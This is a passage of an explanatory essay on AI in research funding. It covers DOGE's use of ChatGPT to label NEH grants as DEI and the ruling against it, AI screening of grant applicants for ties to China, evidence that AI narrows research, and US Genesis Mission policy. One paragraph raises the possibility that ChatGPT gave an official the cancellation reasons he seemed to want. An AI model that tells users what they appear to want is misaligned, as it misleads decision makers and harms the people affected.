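Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into lists that also included the staff's ratings, and sent them to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any project whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent most of the cancellation notices the next day, from an email address outside the NEH and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version of the notice cited the president's agenda and claimed that the matter was too urgent for the usual notification process. It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients couldn't tell from it that their projects had been given a label they could dispute.

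| Stage | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Cavanaugh's first list of Biden-era grants | 1,295 |
| Rows in the ChatGPT spreadsheet | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI and cancelled | 1,057 |
| All grants on the cancellation lists | about 1,477 |
| Biden-era grants spared | about 40 |

The amount of money involved is less clear. Cavanaugh's first list showed about $322 million still to pay. McMahon puts the value of the cancelled grants at over $100 million, while DOGE claimed $163 million in savings.

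Cancelling a grant can do more harm than rejecting an application, because the recipient has already made plans around the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had a $60,000 NEH fellowship for 2025 to write a book about consciousness. According to the lawsuit, the terms required her to take leave from teaching. DOGE cancelled the fellowship in April, before the NEH had paid her in full.

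### Mistaken labels

Many of ChatGPT's answers make little sense, including these:

| Project | Why ChatGPT connected it with DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops orchestra broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
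| Building an exhibit around a whale skeleton | Creates an "inclusive" experience |
| Studying how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Shows the industry's influence on local officials |
| Putting antique books with movable flaps online | Promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

The wording of the question probably explains many of these mistakes. Almost any humanities project concerns somebody's culture or makes something available to more people, so it relates to inclusion at least a little. ChatGPT also had to answer yes or no, and couldn't say that the connection was weak or the description too short. Sometimes it seems to have based its answer on a single word, such as "inclusive" in the whaling museum's own description of its exhibit.

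Another possible explanation, from McMahon, is that ChatGPT gave Fox reasons to cancel grants because the repeated requests suggested that Fox wanted them. LLMs sometimes give users the answers they seem to want, but Fox's standard question didn't mention cancellation. Researchers could test these explanations by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions again and asking whether each project's main purpose is to promote DEI. If most of the odd answers disappeared, the problem was more with the question than the model.

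### Accurate labels

Other labels were accurate by Fox's understanding of DEI. ChatGPT labeled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the label in his testimony, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". McDonald didn't think the film involved DEI. Nobody had settled what the term meant, so no model could have satisfied both of them.

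ChatGPT also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. These answers are consistent if DEI means anything to do with an ethnic minority, but applying that definition meant withdrawing money because of the ethnicity of the people in the project.

The test also contradicted the law that created the NEH. Congress told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to scholars from traditionally underrepresented groups. Even an accurate search for DEI would have flagged many of the grants that best fit the agency's legal purpose.

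### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that a new administration may set its own priorities and reduce waste, and that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech. Judge McMahon accepted that the government may set lawful priorities for future grants, but found that it had violated the constitutional right to free speech by cancelling existing grants because it disliked their ideas or associated them with the Biden administration. McMahon also found that it had violated the guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

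DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants. The government said that McDonald had made the final decisions, but he had told DOGE otherwise in an email, and he couldn't explain why some grants had not been canceled.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Under the ruling, an agency that adopts an AI system's answers is responsible for them as if its own staff had written them. This may be the most important part of the ruling for other funders, although other courts don't have to follow it.

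ChatGPT's mistakes had little effect on the outcome of the case. McMahon wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because DOGE cancelled any grant with the label.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, called this a "complete victory" that reinstated every grant. But the order doesn't require the government to pay immediately, and recipients may have to sue separately for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. The government had argued that the whole case belonged there. The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in two emergency orders in 2025, so the ruling is probably most open to challenge on jurisdiction.

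Courts are still hearing similar disputes over other grants. Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to suspend her judgment that the government can't cancel existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. The Supreme Court also declined to hear a case about DEI-related cuts to grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, but that doesn't settle the legal question nationwide.

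### What a better model would have changed

In the NEH cancellations, the model misread grants, the criterion was vague and unlawful, and officials adopted the model's answers without reading the applications. A better model would have fixed only some of the misreadings, which would have saved few grants.

About 420 of the cancelled grants had no DEI mark, and only about 40 grants survived, so DOGE cancelled roughly 91% of the unmarked grants. Suppose half of the 1,057 marks were wrong. If a perfect model had removed those wrong marks and DOGE had treated the grants like the other unmarked ones, about 46 more would have survived, or 3% of the total it cancelled.

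A better model would also have applied the unlawful criterion more thoroughly, since it could have found projects about minorities even when the descriptions barely mentioned them. AI wasn't necessary for this kind of harm. Fox's keyword search had already picked out a virtual-reality project about Native American sites and a book about prisoners' activism over HIV. ChatGPT mainly added speed and a separate explanation for each grant, which made it look as if someone had considered each one individually.

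Reading the applications would have caught many of the mistakes. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,057 marked grants would have taken about 530 hours, or less than three weeks for five people. That is not much time when more than $100 million is at stake. But a careful reader who shared Fox's idea of DEI would still have cancelled the Colfax film.

The reader also needs the power to overturn the decision. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, either of two readers can save a proposal flagged by the software. McDonald, the head of the agency, objected to some of the labels but couldn't save any of the grants that DOGE wanted to cancel. A more accurate model could weaken this check, since officials have less reason to read the applications when the model's answers usually look sensible.

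### The Pentagon's search for ties to China

Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon's inspector general found two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, mainly China. If those two people checked every award once a year, they would have about nine minutes for each. The Pentagon now says computers will screen the academics.

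The screening covers research that scientists can publish openly, so working with foreigners is often normal and legal. Under the Pentagon's rules, a US researcher cannot lose funding just for writing a paper with a scientist in China. The department has to assess what each researcher has disclosed about outside money and affiliations. Software can search these records quickly, but telling a harmless collaboration from a secret arrangement may be much harder.

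David Cattler, who used to run the agency that vets people for security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but that human analysts should assess context and intent. Other experts warn that AI could confuse the timing or nature of a partnership and miss real espionage. Some academics fear that it could instead flag innocent researchers. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud, then dropped nearly all the charges.

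The software is likely to both flag innocent awards and miss real cases, because real cases are probably rare. Suppose that 27 of the 27,000 awards involve a serious hidden tie, and that the software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would catch about 24 real cases, miss about three, and flag about 540 innocent awards, so only about one flag in 23 would be right.

Software like this could still be useful if people investigated the flags. Each of the two overseers would have about 280, enough to spend most of a working day on each one. But if the department withheld money from everyone flagged, nearly all the people it punished would be innocent. They would probably include a disproportionate number of researchers with Chinese names or colleagues, because the software would find more connections to flag.

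A better model would help more here than it would have at the NEH, because the Pentagon's rules are clearer than Fox's question. Under those rules, one common connection is not enough to deny funding. A model that could reliably distinguish a current job at a Chinese university from one that ended years ago would raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer cases. It still couldn't judge intent from a list of affiliations, so an analyst would have to investigate before the department withheld any money.

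### The Transportation Department's checks on applicants

The Transportation Department is also using AI to look for links between research grant applicants and potential adversaries. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reported in October that the department was deepening its background checks on the people and organisations that apply.

Checking applicants before making an award avoids the disruption that Balog suffered, but it can make mistakes harder to discover. The NEH recipients knew they had lost their grants and could sue and obtain the government's records. An applicant who gets an ordinary rejection letter may not know whether reviewers disliked the proposal or software confused the applicant with someone with the same name.

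The department could prevent some of these mistakes by telling applicants which link the software found and letting them correct it before an official decides. It may have to withhold some details for security reasons, but it could usually disclose a link that came from public records. To find out what the software misses, investigators would also need to check a random sample of the applicants it didn't flag.

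## Evidence that machine guidance narrows research

The officials who cancelled the humanities grants meant to stop funding certain subjects, but an AI system could narrow research without anyone intending it, by repeatedly steering money towards questions that are already well funded. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that funders who use AI naively to evaluate grants may reward proposals for resembling past research.

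No study seems to have compared what a funder supports when it uses AI and when it doesn't, to test whether AI narrows research. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and studies of research done with AI, so any conclusion about funding is an inference.

### How a small lead can grow

Suppose two fields attract equal numbers of applications of equal merit, but one of them holds 60% of past awards. A model trained on those awards learns that proposals from that field are more likely to win. The funder follows the model, and its new awards become the training data for the next round. If $s_t$ is the larger field's share in round $t$, a simple version of this feedback loop raises the odds in its favour to some power $p$ each time:

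$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}}=\left(\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\right)^p$$

| Power | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the power for a real funder could have any value. At a power of 1, the model reproduces the old shares, so the undeserved lead never goes away. Below 1, something such as money reserved for the smaller field pulls the shares back towards equality.

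A funder that ranks proposals by their predicted chance of winning can easily end up above 1. In the extreme case, the model can tell proposals apart only by field. It then ranks every proposal from the larger field above every proposal from the smaller one, and the larger field can receive all the money in a single round.

A field may also lead because its proposals are better, and then it should get more money. But the model can't distinguish a deserved lead from an undeserved one because both produce the same record of awards, a flaw it shares with self-fulfilling forecasts.

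### Why a better shared judge can make the group worse

Variety can also disappear when several funders use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied this problem for employers. In their main model, two employers each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both. They hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either employer's staff, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

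The same logic applies to two funders that each pay for one of three proposals, worth 100, 50 and 0 points. Suppose each funder's own panel ranks the best proposal first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average values are:

| Who uses the algorithm | Funder A gets | Funder B gets | Total |
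|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.1 | 62.1 | 124.1 |
| Only A | 63.8 | 61.4 | 125.3 |
| Both | 61.8 | 61.8 | 123.6 |

Each funder does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If B keeps its panel, A gets 63.8 by switching and 62.1 by keeping its own. If B has switched, A gets 61.8 by switching and 61.4 by keeping its panel. Both therefore adopt the algorithm, and both end up slightly worse off than when they started.

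The loss occurs because funders that use the same algorithm repeat its mistakes. When the first funder follows the algorithm and misses the best proposal, a second funder picks that proposal 73% of the time if it uses its own panel, but only 68% of the time if it also uses the algorithm's list. The second funder's own panel is more useful in this case, even though the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

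Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this model of errors, some algorithm can create the trap no matter how accurate the human judges are. They also describe a second model under which sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and a third under which it can help. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the panels also leaves everyone better off. The losses in their examples are modest, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another with three employers.

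Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) also put a limit on the damage. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, they prove that decision makers who each choose the advice that suits them best will together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 article is by Jon Kleinberg.) The guarantee requires that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens as advice becomes more biased and disappears with enough bias. Research funding may well fail to meet the ordering condition, because a model that has learned reviewers' bias against innovative work could rank a brilliant but strange proposal below a dull one more often than not.

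When funders all use the same model, rejected applicants lose more than science does, because other researchers receive the money instead. Suppose an excellent but unusual proposal has a 30% chance with any one panel. An applicant who tries four funders with independent panels has a 76% chance of winning at least once. Now suppose all four funders adopt the same model, which selects 40% of such proposals and always gives the same result for the same proposal. Each funder now selects more of these excellent proposals, but 60% of the applicants are rejected by all four, up from 24%.

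### Simulated research communities

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens when researchers all take advice from AI. In the simulation, 100 teams work on the same problem. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular method, and the value of each decision depends on several others. In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour, try a change of its own or ask an AI system for advice. The AI can advise on only ten of the decisions. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

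In the first version, the AI recommends that every team copy the ten settings of whichever team is doing best. This reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average, but light or moderate use improved the final results when those ten settings had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets depended more on each other, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use made the results worse. The leading team's settings may not suit a team that has made different choices elsewhere.

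The advice could also do more harm in more capable communities. When each team could explore 15 of the 20 decisions on its own, the advice brought early gains that often turned into losses, because everyone settled too soon on a strategy that was good but not the best.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the AI picked a team at random from the top 10% and recommended its settings, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the second, the AI suggested the best single change to each team's existing strategy, which improved results on a much wider range of problems. With light use, the second remedy also preserved as much variety as there was without AI, or slightly more.

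The second remedy looks better in the simulation than it would in a laboratory, because the AI knew exactly what each change would achieve. The teams could also see immediately whether advice was good, while real researchers may follow bad advice for years. The result is still relevant to funders that give applicants AI feedback, because feedback on improving an applicant's own plan should preserve more variety than feedback that pushes every plan towards last year's winners.

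### AI readers that follow the crowd

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 separate copies of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each copy, or agent, chose which articles to read in full, with no limit on the number. The agents worked one after another in ten communities of 100. In five of these communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had picked each article.

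| | Earlier choices hidden | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Articles picked per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Articles picked at least once in a community (average) | 75 | 53 |
| Articles picked at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Articles that received 80% of a community's picks (average) | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The overall order of popularity was almost the same in both groups, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so visible choices mostly strengthened existing favourites. But random early picks could also create favourites. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave five invented picks at the start to a random half of 20 articles of middling popularity, switching the halves between communities. Later agents picked an article 60% of the time when it had this head start, compared with 14% when it didn't.

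Even the agents that couldn't see earlier choices made similar selections. Of the 114 articles, 24 were not chosen by any of 500 such agents, and one article was on the list of every agent in the experiment. There was no human comparison group, so economists might have chosen just as uniformly. The agents also chose among finished articles that had passed peer review, all from one journal. Still, a funder that uses several AI judges should keep their scores hidden from one another until all have finished.

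### The range of research done with AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for narrowing across 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from older machine-learning methods to LLMs, and found about 311,000.

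Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These gaps don't measure how much AI helped, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages in output and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish the cause.

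To measure the range of topics, they converted each paper into a list of numbers, as the Swiss reviewer-matching software does, then compared the spread of equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers. The AI batches covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were drawing on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

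The 4.63% is the gap between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much, because AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. AI papers could add to the overall range while being more alike among themselves. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use AI. Both findings can be true, since each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate in fewer areas.

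Hao and colleagues also looked at why AI research clusters in certain topics. The main factor appeared to be how much data already existed on a topic. A topic's funding priority was almost unrelated to the clustering.

### The streetlight effect

Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate data can have this effect even on people who reason perfectly well.

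Here is an example of their model with invented numbers. Five research groups each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worthless, a 20% chance of being worth 30 points and a 10% chance of being worth 100. Groups can work on the same project without reducing its value to any of them, and everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again. With no data at the start, the groups try all five projects and then move to the best one. They have a 41% chance of finding a project worth 100, and each group earns about 70 points on average over the two rounds.

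Now suppose a database shows that one project is worth 30 points. An untried project is worth only 16 on average, so a group that explores gives up 14 points in the first round for a 10% chance of finding a project worth 70 points more in the second, an average gain of 7. Each group ignores the value of its discoveries to the other four, so every group chooses the known project twice and earns 60 points. Nobody finds the project worth 100, if it exists.

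Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea with volunteers who played a similar game for money. Showing them a medium-value option reduced their chance of finding the best one by 56% and their total earnings by 5%. Showing them a poor option made no significant difference, and showing them the best one helped.

The researchers then examined the search for genes behind 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough later was 16 percentage points less likely than if the early finds had all looked poor. A moderately promising find delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

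Hoelzemann and colleagues checked whether these diseases might just be harder to understand. Scientists can study a gene more cheaply if mice have it too, so such genes tended to get attention first, whatever their importance to human disease. Using this more or less accidental variation in the early finds, the researchers reached the same conclusion.

The streetlight effect arose without AI, but AI could strengthen it by making existing data even easier to use. A funder's model would probably also give higher scores to proposals with promising early evidence. The effect was weaker in areas with more competition, where latecomers to a known project get less of the reward. A funder could apply the same principle by paying more for the first test of an untried idea than for the tenth study of a promising one.

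### Human panels and instructions to seek variety

Defenders of AI can reply that human reviewers are also biased against innovative work, as Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found among medical researchers in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Human review can also create the feedback loop, since past winners often become reviewers. A funder should therefore ask whether AI narrows its choices more than its panels already do.

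Telling an AI system to reward variety may not stop it from narrowing the research a funder supports, because similar instructions have had disappointing results when AI generates ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) analysed 219,655 research ideas from five kinds of AI system running on five LLMs. Although all the systems were told to be novel, their ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research area. The ideas also stayed closer to the papers the AI had started from than later human work did.

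Even the most strongly worded prompt for novelty did not prevent narrowing. It instructed one system's agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The system's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, but they were also the most similar to one another.

Assigning topics works better. In one test in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote about 1,100 proposals on automated research under each of four sets of instructions. *IdeaTaste* compares how many different tasks the proposals addressed with how many an equal number of human papers addressed.

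| What each AI agent received | Different tasks |
|---|---|
| The general subject only | 36 |
| A list of common topics and how crowded each one was | 39 |
| An assigned topic | 125 |
| An assigned topic and access to earlier agents' proposals | 192 |
| Human papers, for comparison | 200 |

Showing the agents which topics were crowded barely changed the range of their research, but assigning each agent a topic more than tripled it. A funder can do something similar by reserving money for particular topics, which is probably more reliable than asking a model to favour novelty.

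More variety doesn't guarantee better research. In a blind review that covered several LLMs, experts rated how likely each idea was to succeed on a scale of 0 to 100. AI proposals averaged 54 if they resembled a recent human paper and 47 if they didn't. Human papers without an AI counterpart averaged 72, so being unusual wasn't a weakness in itself. A novelty bonus would favor both the unusual AI proposals and the unusual human ideas, and the funder would still need someone to tell them apart.

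Selecting proposals is easier than inventing them in one respect, because software can measure how similar each proposal is to the others and limit how many near-duplicates get funded. A human panel would struggle to do that for several hundred applications.

### What could preserve variety

One remedy is an exploration budget, money the funder sets aside for work its model would not choose. In the first example with a power of 1.5, if the funder divides 20% of its awards equally between the two fields, the larger field's share rises to 62%, 64% and 66% over three rounds instead of 65%, 71% and 80%. It eventually levels off at about 84% instead of approaching 100%.

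The reserved share has to exceed $1-1/p$ to bring the fields back to equality, which is a third of all awards when the power $p$ is 1.5 but only 9% when it is 1.1. A small reserved share can therefore correct a weak feedback loop but only slow a strong one. The calculation also assumes that the funder includes the reserved awards in the model's training data.

Random awards are a simple way to spend such a budget, and they can sacrifice little of the benefit of selecting proposals by score. Suppose a funder supports the top 20% of proposals and scores follow a bell curve. If it instead gives a tenth of its awards by lottery to proposals from the rest of the top half, it loses only about 3% of that benefit. Drawing from all the remaining proposals would lose about 9%, because the draw includes more weak work, but it could also reach good proposals that the model ranks near the bottom. A partial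 lottery among high scorers can't reach those proposals, and the random advice in the simulation has the same weakness.

Using different models only partly solves the problem. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different LLMs were further apart than ideas from the same one, but using different LLMs closed less than half of the gap with human papers. Models trained on much the same text seem to favour similar ideas. A funder could get more independent judgements by having only people judge some competitions. In the two-funder example, the total value is highest when one funder uses the algorithm and the other keeps its panel. Neither would volunteer to keep its panel, because the funder that does so gets less of the value, but an organisation such as UKRI could decide which of its research councils use the algorithm.

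Audits would show whether any of this is necessary. Reviewing a random sample of rejected proposals, as the "la Caixa" Foundation could do, reveals individual mistakes. A funder should also compare how varied the funded proposals are with how varied the applications were, and check whether the gap grows after it introduces AI, to detect narrowing. Applying the same measure to earlier rounds judged by people would test the objection that panels are no better.

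The funder could estimate the power of its own feedback loop. If a field's share of awards rises from 60% to 63% with no change in the number or quality of applications, the power is about 1.3. One round wouldn't be enough for a reliable estimate, because with 200 awards a share can easily move three points by chance.

Studying rejected proposals misses the ideas that researchers never submitted. Researchers who expect a model to mark down unusual work may stop proposing it. The funded projects would then look as varied as the applications, even though both had narrowed. A funder therefore also needs to track the variety of its applications over time, starting before it announces that it will use AI.

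## National research agendas and the question of who should choose

Anyone who wants to protect variety in research has to decide which fields need protecting. National governments make the largest of these decisions, and the United States is now making them while it builds AI into its research system, mainly through a programme called the Genesis Mission.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. He directed the Department of Energy to link the government's supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and data. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a White House report by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, gives the official account. The department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 people and receive roughly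 $20 billion a year. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies and chipmakers.

The administration named fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, and the mission requires department officials to identify at least 20 challenges of national importance within them. The list is due for review every year, and other agencies may propose additions.

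The AI systems have more freedom within each challenge. In an automated laboratory, software can propose a hypothesis, have robots test it, interpret the result and choose the next experiment. The national laboratories already have prototypes, such as the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials. In a search for a better battery material, a system like this might choose thousands of experiments without anyone approving each one. People would still have chosen to work on batteries, set the budget and defined "better". That definition matters because a system that optimises only for energy stored per kilogram may favour a material that depends on a scarce metal.

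AI also affects the list of challenges, even though it doesn't choose them. Kratsios writes that a problem suits today's AI if it has a vast number of possible answers, plenty of structured data and a clear measure of progress, conditions close to those Demis Hassabis lists. An important problem with poor data is therefore less likely to qualify. In the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), a pioneer of robot scientists, judges that people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

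### The White House plan for grants

One of the main subjects of the Kratsios report, which came out on 21 July 2026, is how the government should fund research. Kratsios accepts that peer review can tell good science from bad, but says that it struggles to tell the exceptional from the merely good and that panels often fund the least divisive ideas. He wants agencies to use other methods alongside it:

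| Method | How it works | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | One reviewer can back an unusual proposal that a panel might reject | The reviewer |
| Long grant to a person | A researcher gets five years or more of support | The funder picks the researcher, who has more freedom to pick the questions |
| Fast grant | Applicants write a few pages and hear within a month | Agency staff or a small group of reviewers |
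| Prize | The funder pays whoever reaches a goal | Officials set the goal |
| Regranting | The funder gives scientists money to pass on to others | The scientists |
| Quadratic funding | The funder adds more to many small donations than to a few large ones | The donors |

The way a panel combines its reviewers' opinions can decide whether an unusual proposal gets funded. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of loving the proposal. The chance that at least three will love it is less than 1%, but the chance that at least one will is 41%. A panel that needs a majority will almost always reject the proposal, while a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal alone, gives it a real chance if the reviewer who loves it still has one. Five copies of the same AI model would offer little of this benefit because they would tend to agree.

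People make the choice in all six methods, but AI has a larger role in the report's ideas for the more distant future. Kratsios suggests that software built to check published results could later judge which machine-generated hypotheses deserve an experiment. He also imagines a market of AI agents in which a funder might offer $1 million for a proven drug target for a rare disease. An agent with a promising lead would offer a smaller reward to anyone who could replicate it, and other agents would bid for the work and hire an automated laboratory. Kratsios says that no mature version of this exists yet, and he expects human judgement to decide which breakthroughs merit large rewards. But the agents would decide where much of the money for smaller rewards went, which would be a form of selection by AI.

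In an attached memo to federal agencies, Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, also ask for "gap maps" that compare each agency's grants with the unsolved problems in its field. Ikeda and Thakur proposed something similar in their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, but they wanted to find the gaps by having AI analyse grant applications. Agencies had 90 days, until about 19 October, to submit plans for carrying out the recommended practices in Kratsios and Vought's memo, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

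The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* called the report timely and constructive. But Neal Lane, who ran the National Science Foundation in the 1990s, was unhappy with the report's dismissive approach to peer review, according to Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report*.

A more serious worry is who gains power when panels lose it. A golden ticket gives power to an independent reviewer. But Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) reports that the same administration has been trying to let political appointees end grants that scientists awarded on merit. A reviewer's bold choice matters little if an appointee can cancel the grant, as officials did with the humanities grants in 2025.

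### Paying for AI and letting it choose

A government can fund the use of AI in science without letting AI choose which research to fund. It can also use AI to help choose projects whether or not they involve AI, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does when it screens biomedical proposals.

US policy so far mainly funds AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios expects overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is about 2.5% of the roughly $200 billion the government spends on research and development each year. Its influence could be larger than its share of spending, because Kratsios and Vought told every research agency to treat support for the Genesis Mission as a central priority.

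Paying for AI can change what scientists study even if no AI system ranks proposals. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, two researchers at Georgetown University and the head of an open-science group observe that money is moving to AI-driven research while other funding is under threat. They also warn that unequal access to AI could concentrate influence among the scientists who have it.

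### Cheap questions and expensive ones

Suppose two research questions each cost $1 million to answer, and the answer to the second is worth three times as much. A funder with $1 million should choose the second. Now suppose a new national platform cuts the cost of answering questions like the first to $100,000. The same money now buys either ten of those answers or one answer to a question like the second. The ten are together worth more than three times as much as the one, so a sensible funder switches without anyone having decided that the second question matters less.

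The switch may well be right, since ten useful answers can be worth more than one excellent one. But the first question became cheap to answer because the government built a platform for it. If the government had built one for the second question instead, the funder would have had even more reason to stay with that question. Comparing the two costs afterwards can make a difference created by a political choice seem to come from the science itself.

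*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), a critical essay from the French computing institute Inria, objects that research outside the Genesis Mission's platform will be slower, less visible and harder to fund, so nobody has to ban it. Jeannot also expects private partners to favour questions that computers can handle and companies can profit from. The essay's main example is climate science, which is missing from the mission's priorities. Jeannot considers the omission deliberate because the administration has cut back climate research elsewhere.

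The omission is real, but its effects are less clear. Better nuclear reactors and materials could reduce emissions, and Kratsios says the mission will release scientific data from several agencies, including the one that monitors the weather and oceans. Neither replaces research into how the climate is changing. A later government could fix part of the problem fairly easily, since a supercomputer that simulates fusion can also simulate the atmosphere. Jeannot notes elsewhere that computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years. Specialised laboratories, curated datasets and trained staff would be harder to redirect.

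Jeannot also defends the old, disorderly way of setting the agenda, in which thousands of researchers followed their own curiosity. Jeannot cites penicillin and the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, neither of which anyone had planned. These examples show what a plan can miss, but not how often undirected research succeeds, because Jeannot doesn't list the projects that led nowhere.

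The government argues that undirected research has also failed the country. Americans invented the flat-panel display and pioneered new battery chemistries, Kratsios writes, but manufacturers in Asia captured production. US companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, so he wants public money to go to problems that companies neglect and that, once solved, would make progress possible on many others, as sequencing the human genome did. He also expects much faster progress. A new material takes around 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and automated experiments might cut that to about two.

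These are reasonable arguments for directing some research, and an elected government has a better claim to direct it than a committee of scientists or a software company. But the arguments don't establish which 20 problems deserve the effort. Kratsios says some areas are too uncertain for anything but open exploration, and the memo asks agencies to spend a larger share of their budgets on foundational research.

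### The case for letting AI set priorities

If officials choose badly, an AI system might do better. No committee can read all the evidence on every disease, crop and energy source, but an AI system could combine far more of it and update its conclusions every week. It could also take account of people whom panels rarely hear from by reading patients' accounts in many languages or surveying millions of people. Lobbyists would have less to offer it because it has no career to advance or old colleagues to please.

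The argument about evidence is the strongest. The argument about representation depends on the data, since people whom committees ignore often leave little written record for a model to learn from. The argument about lobbying is the weakest. Lobbyists could target the officials who set the system's goal or the company that built it, or publish large amounts of text for it to read. One successful effort might then influence every decision the system makes, whereas a lobbyist today has to persuade many committees.

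Even a system with perfect evidence would have to weigh things that have no common unit. Suppose a funder can afford one of three programmes, and an AI system has forecast their results exactly:

| Programme | Lives saved | Years gained per life | Total years gained | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood cancer | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | Now |
| Heart disease in old age | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | Now |
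| New antibiotics | 20,000 | 30 | 600,000 | In 60 years |

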